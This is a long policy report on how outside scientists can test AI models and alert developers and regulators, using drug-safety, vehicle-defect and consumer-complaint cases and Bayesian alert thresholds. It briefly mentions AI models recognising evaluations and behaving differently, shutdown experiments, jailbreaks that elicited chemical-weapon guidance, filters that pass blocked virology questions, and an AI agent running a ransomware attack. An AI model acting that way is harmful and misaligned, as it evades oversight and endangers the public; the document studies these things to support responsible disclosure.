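Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined these summaries with FDA documents and published papers. They screened 116 trials and found 48 that met their criteria. Six had recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which left 42. GSK had posted 26 of these online, but no journal had published them. The odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Heart attacks were rare in the trials, so this means patients who took rosiglitazone had roughly 43% more of them, or two or three extra per 1,000 patients. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, but the interval, from 0.98 to 2.74, included 1, which would mean no effect.

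The raw totals would have given the opposite impression, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%). One long trial put twice as many patients in the comparison group as in the rosiglitazone group, which raised the comparison group's total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results. AI researchers who pool tests of different lengths or difficulty need to do the same.

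The result was fragile because it depended on so few heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in how doctors had classified events could alter it, and they asked GSK to share its full data with independent academics. The results of such analyses can also vary substantially with the method used (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009, *Rosiglitazone*). When other researchers used different statistical corrections, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant (*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*).

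GSK's own staff took the finding seriously. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) describes internal emails that a US Senate committee later released. A reviewer had improperly faxed the unpublished paper to GSK, whose statisticians found no statistical reason to disregard it. The company's research director wrote that the FDA, GSK and Nissen had reached comparable conclusions, with estimates of the increase in risk ranging from 30% to 43%.

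The FDA issued a safety alert about rosiglitazone on 21 May 2007, the day the paper appeared. In July its outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, although nearly all of them wanted to keep it on sale. The FDA required a prominent warning later that year. In September 2010 it limited the drug mainly to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines, and European regulators suspended sales. Doctors and patients would have to enrol in a special programme, and from November 2011 only certified mail-order pharmacies could supply the drug (FDA, 2011).

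The FDA then changed its mind because of a large trial called RECORD. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found almost no difference in the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. The trial recorded too few heart attacks to show whether rosiglitazone made them more likely (the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63). Nissen objected that the trial had probably missed most of the heart attacks. He added that GSK had acknowledged that 40% of the patients were no longer taking rosiglitazone by the end. A trial tends to underestimate a drug's harm if many patients stop taking it.

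The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the data, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the institute confirmed the original findings. In November 2013 the FDA required that the limits on prescribing and dispensing be removed. *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013) explains that the agency had decided the data did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with two standard diabetes drugs. In *Rosiglitazone*, Nissen (2013) called the affair "regulatory hubris".

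In 2020, Wallach, Wang and colleagues analysed the kind of data Nissen and Wolski had asked for, using individual records for 21,156 patients in 33 trials. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* reports an odds ratio of 1.17 for heart attacks (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51) and 1.54 for heart failure (1.14 to 2.09). In 26 of the 29 trials they compared with GSK's summaries, the patient records contained more heart attacks than the summaries did.

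The 2007 paper probably overstated the risk of heart attacks, but the two intervals overlap, so the later study did not refute it. The evidence for heart failure is much stronger, and regulators had warned about it before 2007. Nissen and Wolski had good reason to demand a review, even though their evidence could not settle the question.

### Ranitidine

Valisure, a small online pharmacy in Connecticut, tests medicines before it sells them. In June 2019 it told the FDA that it had found NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in ranitidine, sold as Zantac (Valisure, 2019). On 9 September it filed a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA must answer, asking for a recall.

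The FDA's limit for NDMA is 96 nanograms a day. According to Emery Pharma (2020), Valisure reported more than 3,000,000 nanograms in a single tablet, over 31,000 times the limit. Valisure found extremely high levels regardless of manufacturer.

The test itself had created much of this NDMA. Valisure heated each sample to 130 °C so that any NDMA would evaporate and the instrument could detect it in the vapour. Pharmaceutical Technology (2019) explains that Valisure had bought equipment the FDA recommended after regulators found NDMA in some blood-pressure drugs. At 130 °C, however, ranitidine reacts with itself and produces NDMA, as Valisure acknowledged in its petition. Valisure also ran cooler tests that imitated the stomach, and found large amounts of NDMA after adding nitrite, a substance found in cured meat.

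On 2 October, less than three weeks after it received the petition, the FDA recommended a testing method that did not require heat. When it used this kind of test, it found far less NDMA, although some products still exceeded the limit.

Emery Pharma, a laboratory in California, filed its own petition in January 2020, warning that ranitidine could also form NDMA if it got warm in storage or transport. The FDA ran further tests, and on 1 April it asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine immediately. It said the impurity increased over time and above normal room temperature. Many samples had contained acceptable amounts, but the agency did not know how long, or in what conditions, people's tablets had been stored, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Removes Ranitidine Products from Market* (2020).

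Valisure was therefore right that ranitidine was unstable and could form NDMA, but badly wrong about how much was in a tablet. Later evidence has also weakened its idea that large amounts form in the body. In 2021 FDA scientists reported a trial in which 18 healthy volunteers excreted no more NDMA after taking ranitidine than after taking a placebo. Litigants still dispute whether the drug has given anyone cancer.

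A behavioural test of an AI model can likewise create the behaviour it is meant to detect, and the confusing instructions in the shutdown experiments probably did this. The university group can guard against this by running its test on an older model that nobody considers dangerous. If that model also gets an alarming score, the test is probably at fault. Valisure's case also supports publishing the full method, since the FDA identified the heating problem so quickly because the petition described the heating.

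### Vehicle-defect petitions

These three cases are famous because regulators acted, so they can't show how often outside warnings succeed. Formal complaint procedures are more useful for that, since their outcomes also include rejections.

In the United States, any interested person can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a suspected safety defect in a vehicle. The petition must state the facts and the order the petitioner wants. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and must publish its reasons for a denial. Petitioners who are denied have little recourse, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that judges cannot review these denials.

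In practice, NHTSA can take much longer than 120 days. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned it about older Jeep Grand Cherokees whose fuel tanks could catch fire in rear-end crashes. NHTSA granted the petition in August 2010, but this only opened an investigation. In June 2013 it asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million Jeeps. Chrysler refused at first, then agreed to recall about 1.6 million.

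In late 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor betting that Tesla's share price would fall, asked NHTSA to recall Tesla's cars, saying they sometimes accelerated by themselves. He had collected well over a hundred complaints from drivers, many of whom had crashed. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021. It found that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal in every crash for which it had usable data. It found no fault in the accelerator pedals, motor controls or brakes that had contributed to any of the incidents.

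Many of these drivers were probably sincere. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake will feel the car surge when they think they are braking, so a hundred honest complaints could all contain the same error. Outsiders who collect posts about AI agents that seem to have disobeyed face a similar problem unless they can also get the logs.

These petitions do not provide a reliable success rate for outside warnings. The share that NHTSA grants would be misleading, because NHTSA granted the Jeep petition in 2010, three years before anyone agreed to a recall. A better measure would use each petition's final outcome and include cases in which the manufacturer fixed the problem while NHTSA was still deciding.

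### British super-complaints

Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, only consumer bodies designated by the government, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can file a super-complaint with the competition regulator. The complaint must concern a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. Within 90 days, the regulator must publish a response that explains what it will do, if anything, and why.

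In 2005 Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. The Office of Fair Trading, then the regulator, referred the market to the Competition Commission in 2007, and in 2009 the Commission decided to ban lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as a loan. Super-complaints about doorstep lending and about banks in Northern Ireland also led to full investigations by the Commission.

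Others failed, at least at first. The Campaign for Real Ale complained in July 2009 about contracts that required pubs to buy beer from the company that owned the building. The Office of Fair Trading replied in October that it had found no competition problem serious enough to act on. In 2016 Which? used a similar procedure to ask the payments regulator for better protection for people whom criminals had tricked into transferring money. The regulator did not make banks repay the victims then, but such a requirement took effect in October 2024.

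In both countries the deadline applies only to the regulator's reply, not to any remedy. A deadline and a duty to give reasons would still help outside scientists, because they would know when to expect an answer and, if the regulator rejected an alert, which part of the evidence it found inadequate.

The two procedures also deal with weak complaints differently. NHTSA has to review petitions from anyone, including people with a financial interest in the result. The British regulator leaves much of the sorting to the designated bodies, so an individual scientist has to persuade one of them first. The EU's qualified alert is closer to the British system, because outsiders have to go through the scientific panel. A super-complaint would not suit most AI alerts, because it covers harm to consumers in a market, and a person harmed by an AI-assisted attack might never have used the model.

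### What the successful cases had that AI lacks

| | Volkswagen | Rosiglitazone | Ranitidine | A closed AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official limit | About 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per km | None for heart attacks | 96 nanograms of NDMA a day | Very few for abilities or behaviour |
| Reported excess | 5 to 35 times the limit | 43% more heart attacks | Over 31,000 times the limit, mostly created by the test | Depends on the claim |
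| How others could check | Drive another car of the same model | Reanalyse the trials or run a new one | Test other tablets, using another method | Query the same version, if it is still available |
| The regulator's strongest tool | Refusing to certify new models | Restricting prescriptions | Requesting a withdrawal | Varies by country |
| Time from the outsiders' publication to the main official action | 16 months | 40 months | Under 7 months | Few cases so far |

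The Volkswagen and ranitidine cases were much easier to argue because numerical limits already existed. Nobody had to decide how much nitrogen oxide was too much, so the dispute was about the measurements and their cause. With rosiglitazone, regulators had to weigh a possible increase in heart attacks against the benefits of lower blood sugar, and American and European officials reached different conclusions.

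Few AI rules set a numerical limit that outsiders can check, as the emissions limit did for Volkswagen's cars. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations determine which rules apply to a model, but a harmless model can exceed them. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which outsiders can't measure in advance. The best substitute is often a developer's own promise, such as xAI's limit on how often its models could lie in an honesty test. But a developer can change its promise, while Volkswagen had to meet a limit set by regulators.

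The size of the effect probably mattered just as much. The West Virginia team needed only two Volkswagens because no ordinary variation between cars could explain emissions 15 or 35 times the limit. Rosiglitazone's reported 43% increase in a rare event was much harder to establish, and data from tens of thousands of patients did not settle it. Some AI claims resemble the Volkswagen case, such as that a filter lets through most of the questions its developer said it would block. Claims about uplift are often more like the rosiglitazone case. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out either no benefit or a large one.

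Anyone with an account can repeat an outsider's test of an AI model by sending it the same questions, which takes minutes and costs little. If the model's weights are downloadable, a regulator can test exactly what the outsiders tested. Closed models are less like cars, because the developer can change or withdraw the version the outsiders tested before the regulator examines it.

The most important difference between these cases and AI may be the regulator's ability to check a warning. CARB had a laboratory, engineers who knew diesel cars, and the power to keep Volkswagen's next models off the market. The FDA could run its own chemical tests and commission a second look at a disputed trial. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the technical skill to test a model, but they rely mostly on agreements with developers and do not license models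 for sale. A regulator with legal powers but few testers might need help from these two bodies to check a warning.

Outsiders could trigger a review without being neutral. Nissen had received research funding from Takeda, which sold a rival diabetes drug, although he required companies to give his consulting fees to charity. Valisure was a business that sold tested medicines, and Sparks hoped to profit if Tesla's shares fell. Checks of their evidence produced different results in each case, but their interests were a good reason to check it carefully. Scientists who warn about AI should therefore disclose their funding and investments.

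The rosiglitazone case also shows how much outsiders can do with a company's own results if it has to publish all of them. AI developers publish only selected results in system cards, and they have no equivalent of GSK's register, which would include unfavourable trials as well as favourable ones. A register of every dangerous-capability test would let outsiders combine the results as Nissen and Wolski did. They would still need the raw data, because summaries can miss harms, as GSK's missed some heart attacks.

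### Where the comparison fails

A diesel car stays much the same for years, so CARB could test Volkswagens in 2015 and expect the software problem from 2013 to still be there unless the company had recalled the cars. An AI developer can change a model or its filters in a week, without telling customers. If the regulator then can't reproduce the outsiders' result, it may conclude that they were wrong, when in fact the developer has fixed the problem or has only blocked the particular questions they asked.

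Quick changes can also be good for safety. Regulators were still approving repairs to Volkswagen's diesels in July 2018, almost three years after the first notice of violation, while an AI developer may be able to tighten a filter on the day it receives an alert. Because the system may change that quickly, outside scientists should save dated evidence before they contact the developer, and ask the regulator to order the developer to preserve the version they tested.

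Volkswagen's software had to recognise only a few fixed test procedures, so measuring emissions during ordinary driving was enough to get around it. A model with evaluation awareness may recognise tests that its developer never anticipated, so testers can't be sure that any test will look like ordinary use to the model.

The drug and car cases also concerned harms that people already understood. Doctors know roughly how many people with diabetes have heart attacks, and chemists can measure NDMA to the nanogram. Regulators have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so they can't calculate a normal rate or an acceptable increase. Outsiders can measure a step towards such a harm, for example better troubleshooting of laboratory work, but a regulator still has to judge how much that step adds to the danger.

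## Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

Suppose the university group tests Model M for a dangerous ability and gets a positive result. Before it sends an alert, the group has to estimate how likely the danger is and decide what likelihood would justify risking a false alarm.

### The probability that the model is dangerous

If 10 of 1,000 comparable models have the dangerous ability, the group's test will flag 8 of those 10, because it flags 80% of dangerous models. It will also flag about 50 of the 990 safe models, because it flags 5% of safe ones. Only 8 of the 58 flagged models are dangerous, so Model M has about a 14% chance of being dangerous.

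This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easier to extend to further tests when written as odds. Before the test, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. A dangerous model is 16 times as likely as a safe one to test positive (80% divided by 5%), so a positive result changes the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. A second, independent positive multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 99, or 72%. If the second test is negative, the probability falls to about 3%, so the group must report negative results too.

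A second positive result adds almost no evidence if both tests have the same flaw. For example, the first test may have wrongly flagged safe models because they had seen the answers in training. If the second test reuses most of the questions and flags all 8 dangerous models again, along with 90% of those safe ones, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises only from 14% to 15%. A useful second test would have new questions and different graders.

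The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%, which is invented. Regulators have confirmed too few dangerous models to provide a real figure.

| Share of comparable models that are dangerous | After one positive test | After two independent positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

The group can estimate its test's false-positive rate by running the test on models that better-equipped testers consider safe. But if the group tests 20 such models and flags none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, a positive result for Model M would mean only a 5% or 6% chance that the model is dangerous.

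Even experts find these calculations hard. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2008), in *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making*, describe an experiment with 48 experienced physicians. Half of them read percentages about a bowel-cancer test and estimated the chance that a patient with a positive result had cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. The most common mistake was to answer with the share of cancers that the test detects. A regulator who made the same mistake would think Model M had an 80% chance of being dangerous. Most of the physicians who read the same facts as plain counts got the answer right, so the alert should give the figure as "8 of 58".

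### The probability that justifies an alert

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the avoidable cost of a miss. If the group sends an alert, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it pays *F* only if the model is safe. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. An alert is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

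*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*M* is the harm that the alert would prevent, minus any harm that even a correct alert would cause. If an attack would cost £1 billion and an alert has a one in ten chance of preventing it, *M* is at most £100 million. It may be much lower for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the copies.

Doctors have used this reasoning since 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold in a form equivalent to 1 / (1 + *M*/*F*), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*. In cybersecurity, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. If *M* is 50 times *F*, the threshold is about 2%.

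With a 14% chance of danger, an alert is worthwhile if a miss would do more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. The group only needs to judge whether the ratio is above that threshold, not its exact value.

Different actions need different levels of certainty. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same idea to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is similar to the group contacting a regulator. The table uses invented figures for the downsides of three steps the group could take.

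| Step | *F* | *M* | Better than silence above | Better than the previous step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question to the developer | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | – |
| Formal alert to a regulator | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 2.3% |
| Public warning | 500 | 1,500 | 25% | 49% |

A private question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but the developer can ignore it, so it also prevents less harm. A public warning may prevent the most harm, but it reaches people who can't check it. With these numbers, a 14% chance of danger justifies a formal alert and a 72% chance justifies going public.

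The last column matters because a public warning can be better than silence but worse than a formal alert. At a probability of 30%, for example, the group should alert the regulator and not the newspapers. If publicity helped attackers enough to reduce *M* for the public warning to 1,000, the formal alert would be better at any probability.

### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots that older pills did. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors and received massive media coverage. Many women stopped taking the pill.

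Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the effect by comparing conceptions, abortions and births before and after that date. In the five months after the warning, conception rates rose by more than 7%, abortion rates by more than 9% and birth rates by 6–7%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and poorer women. *Risk Communication*, an encyclopedia entry by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, reports 26,000 additional conceptions and 13,600 additional abortions over the following year, though the warning may not have caused all of them.

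The doubled risk was an increase from 3 in 20,000 women to 6 in 20,000. Pregnancy raises the risk to 12 in 20,000, so a woman who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant faced twice the risk she was trying to avoid. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, argues that the committee and the media would have prevented the panic by reporting the absolute increase. Nobody can test that, but the absolute figures would probably have helped.

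The warning seems to have been broadly right about the clots, although Del Bono and colleagues wrote that later evidence had disproved the original studies. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* gives European Medicines Agency estimates of 9–12 clots a year per 10,000 women on the pills in question, compared with 5–7 on older pills. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports that by the end of 1998, three major studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk, while three sponsored studies had not.

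The warning would have prevented about 150 clots a year for every million women who switched to an older pill, according to the 1995 figures, or roughly 450 according to the later estimates. If the warning had been false, it would presumably have caused the same unwanted pregnancies and prevented no clots.

Warning that a model "doubles" an attacker's chance of success could mislead, because the chance may have risen only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Scientists should also consider what people would use instead of the model. A company that drops it after a public warning might switch to a downloadable model with no safeguards.

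### The 80% ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. They classed eight criminal groups as "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups, without showing that AI played a part in each one.

The total of 2,811 attacks also looks wrong. A reviewer could have added up a column in a later table and found that the ten groups listed there made exactly 2,811 attacks in 2024. Siegel and colleagues therefore seem to have left every other ransomware group out of the total. If so, the 80% is only eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, all of which the table's heading describes as associated with AI.

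Others repeated the figure before anyone withdrew it. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told security professionals that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Then Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT's Sloan School of Management took the paper down. Siegel said he and his co-authors were revising it, and that its main points were that criminals were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this.

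The withdrawal did not undo the publicity. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that TechRadar had published an uncritical story about the 80% figure. TechRadar did not update that story or mention it when reporting the withdrawal.

A false figure like this can divert money from ordinary defences. Beaumont says attackers usually get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated, and a company that spent its budget on AI threats might neglect both problems. A false figure can also make a later, better-supported warning harder to believe. In July 2026, when Sysdig described a ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out by itself, anyone who remembered the 80% figure had a reason to be sceptical.

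### The costs of silence

A false alarm about an AI model would do similar harm. Customers could lose a useful tool, and the developer could lose business and spend weeks answering questions. The regulator's staff would have less time for other models and might read the group's next alert less carefully. Criminals may also learn from a public alert which model to try, and this does the most harm when the alert is correct.

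If the group keeps quiet about a real danger, the victims of an attack bear most of the harm. The developer loses a chance to fix the problem before anyone exploits it, and other scientists may spend months rediscovering it. The group may also damage its reputation if people learn that it had the evidence and did nothing. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can see them at the time.

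Fear of alarming the public can also suppress a reasonable suspicion. In the 1960s, British doctors used hormone tablets such as Primodos to test women for pregnancy. Isabel Gal, who was studying spina bifida, suspected that the tests harmed fetuses. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes her correspondence with William Inman, a doctor at the drug-safety regulator. He doubted her methods but agreed privately that the tests were "not essential", since safer tests existed. But the tablets contained hormones similar to those in the contraceptive pill, and he feared that publicity would make women stop taking the pill. He later recalled being advised not to discuss these possibilities.

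Scientists still disagree about whether the tests caused harm. A British government review in 2017 found that the evidence did not support a causal link, while *Oral hormone pregnancy tests and the risks of congenital malformations* pooled the available studies and found an association. Even so, the case for warning doctors early and privately was good, because they could easily have switched to another pregnancy test and most of the harm that Inman feared came from publicity.

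Silence can also make a later scare worse. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* says that users of contraceptive pills in France knew little about the clotting risks. In December 2012, a young woman who had suffered a debilitating stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued the manufacturer and the drug regulator, and a public uproar followed.

### Whether extreme stakes justify almost any alert

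If a model might help cause a pandemic, *M* could be ten million times *F*. The threshold would then be about 1 in 10 million, and almost any suspicion would justify an alert. This is an extreme version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof.

Regulators have limited time. Suppose the regulator can investigate 20 models a year, and the group warns it about all 1,000 models in the earlier example. If the regulator picks 20 at random, it will on average find 0.2 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the group reports only the 58 models that failed one test, the regulator will find about 3. If it reports only the 9 that failed two independent tests, the regulator can investigate them all and will find about 6.

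A larger *M* does not solve this problem, because *F* increases with it. A false alarm can do as much harm as a miss if it displaces an investigation into a dangerous model. When every investigation displaces another, the regulator should ask which model is more likely to be dangerous, because the size of a possible catastrophe does not help it choose between them if it is the same for both.

Repeated false alarms also reduce trust. If each one makes a regulator 5% less likely to act on the next alert, its likelihood of acting will fall by almost two-thirds after 20. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models how an intelligence analyst should warn a decision-maker, shows why the author of an alert needs to have something at stake. If the analyst can ignore the possibility of a false alert, the best strategy is to immediately issue the most severe alert that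 carries no penalty, and a regulator who knows this has little reason to listen.

The argument also relies on probabilities that nobody can estimate. No test of Model M could distinguish a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 10 billion chance, yet the first would meet the threshold and the second would fall far short. One could just as easily invent tiny probabilities that count against issuing the alert, such as the chance that it might give a terrorist the idea of using the model.

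A sensible minimum is evidence the group would be much less likely to see if the model were safe. If every chatbot gives the same alarming answer, that answer is almost no evidence that Model M is more dangerous than the others, however bad a pandemic would be.

High stakes should still lower the threshold for warning a regulator when the group does have such evidence. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* found that if a system only sends alerts when it predicts shaking strong enough to cause damage, the most common outcome is a missed alert. It recommends warning people at a much lower level of predicted shaking, especially if they can tolerate false alerts. Similarly, a 5% chance that a model could help cause a pandemic is a good reason to contact a regulator, and it would be reckless to wait until the chance reached 50%.

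### Checks that reduce the cost of a false alarm

Before sending an alert, the group should give its draft and raw data to someone who expects the claim to be wrong. At least one reviewer should work in the claim's field, as Beaumont did. Reviewers should recalculate every total and look for an innocent explanation that the group has not ruled out.

The group should also ask a second team to repeat the test with its own questions and graders. In the earlier example, requiring two independent positive results reduces the number of safe models reported from about 50 to 2 or 3, but also reduces the number of dangerous models reported from 8 to 6.

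Waiting can also do harm. In a simulated epidemic, *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) found that tripling the penalty for a false alarm reduced the chance of one from 21.4% to 5.3%, but the average announcement came about 40% later. If the danger looks urgent and the group has already saved its evidence, it can question the developer privately while the second team works.

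The alert should state the group's confidence as a probability and give the assumptions behind it. *Communicating health risks in science publications* (Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2018) argues that badly communicated research can do as much damage as badly conducted research, and that the fault often lies with researchers rather than journalists. A stated probability also protects the group's reputation. If the group gives a model a 14% chance of being dangerous, readers should expect about six of every seven such alerts to be false alarms. Over many alerts, readers can check whether the group's probabilities are accurate.

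Finally, to prepare for correcting a mistake, the group should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the alert, and keep a list of everyone who received it. Any correction should identify the error. An editor's note on Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, on MIT Sloan's website, says only that the article no longer refers to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't tell readers who had already repeated the 80% figure what was wrong with it.

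## Writing the alert and choosing who receives it

An alert is more useful if the recipient can repeat the test without writing back for details. Few reporting forms collect enough detail for this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that most collect only the model's name or leave anything else to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the channel the tester used (a website, an API or another company's product) and the tester's location, which can affect which laws apply.

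### What the file contains

The university group can put its case in a file with nine short parts. In this fictional example, the group makes the narrower of its two claims, that Model M's filters do not work as described in the system card.

| Part | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M answers most of the questions about dangerous viruses that its system card says it blocks. |
| Version and dates | Version 3.1, public API, default settings, queried from Britain, 2–13 March |
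| Method | Two virologists wrote 50 questions from the card's own description. We asked each one once, in plain words, and made no attempt to defeat the filter. |
| Result | The model answered 40 of 50, or 80% (95% interval 67% to 89%). A second team with its own questions got answers to 34 of 45. |
| Other explanations tested | *The questions were harmless:* three outside virologists judged that 47 of the 50 fitted the card's description. *The answers were useless:* they found 31 of the 40 correct. *The filter failed briefly:* the model answered 19 of 25 questions in the first week and 21 of 25 in the second. |
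| What the developer knows | We sent it this file on 16 March. It acknowledged the file the next day but has not explained the result. We plan to publish a summary on 30 April. |
| Interests | Our university paid for the work. One author advised a competitor in 2024. |
| Request | Obtain the filter's records for 2–13 March, have the developer preserve version 3.1, and ask a government institute to repeat the test. |
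| What would change our minds | We will withdraw the claim if a repeat on the preserved version gets fewer than 10 answers from 50, or if the records show that our account had unusual settings. |

The request should fit the recipient's powers. An attorney general can demand records and an institute can repeat the test, but a journalist can only ask for information.

It is easy to leave the publication date out of an alert. Organisations that handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public or soon will be, because it affects how urgently they treat it. Only two of the 12 forms include a question about this.

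### Keeping hazardous details in an annex

The 50 questions and the model's answers would let a regulator check the result, but the correct answers might also help someone grow a virus. The group should therefore write a public summary with the nine parts above and a restricted annex with the questions, answers, code and logs. The annex should go only to people who will repeat the test or fix the fault.

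In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make a similar distinction for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed delay has passed.

Even with the transcripts removed, a summary can reveal the method if it names the language or phrasing that defeated a filter. One way to check is to ask a colleague who hasn't seen the annex whether they could reproduce the failure from the summary. In the fictional case they probably could, since plain questions were enough to cause it, so even the summary should stay private while the developer repairs the filter.

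The group can publish a cryptographic hash of the annex so that it can still prove later what it knew and when. The hash is a short code computed from the file. It would change if anyone altered a single character, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents.

Every extra copy of the annex increases the risk of a leak, so the group should encrypt it, record who has it, and offer it on request instead of attaching it to the first email. Sexual images of children should never go into an annex, even as evidence. The group should ask the police or a designated hotline what to do.

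### Telling the developer

Only the developer can repair a closed model, so it should normally hear about the problem before the regulator or at the same time. Finding the right person to tell can be hard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google offers buttons inside the product instead, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found no way to describe a method and got no acknowledgement.

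In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but got only an automated response.

For someone who wants to alert a regulator, the existing reporting routes can be worse than an unanswered email because they can restrict what that person may disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, that cover outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. The university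 group's virology result falls within this subject, so the group might lose the right to send the alert if it submitted the result to a bounty first.

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. If a jailbreak becomes public before it is fixed, attackers gain a working method, and the same method often works on other companies' models, which may take longer to fix. Withholding the exact prompts can therefore be justified even after the first company has repaired its model, but this doesn't justify hiding the flaw from governments or from other developers whose models share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the present agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public, and want exceptions that allow disclosure to governments and affected developers.

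They also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to grade them low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He says companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. FAR.AI might gain from more outside testing, and Gleave sits on the EU's scientific panel, but anyone can check the complaint by reading the bounty terms.

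Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. It pays nothing and does not cover biology. For other subjects, the group can use the contact point that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish whenever they release a new frontier model.

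### Using a coordinator

A coordinator receives a report, passes it to every affected company, and arranges when everyone will publish. The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software flaws since 1988. A coordinator is most useful when the same fault affects several developers' models, because no single company can then suppress the report.

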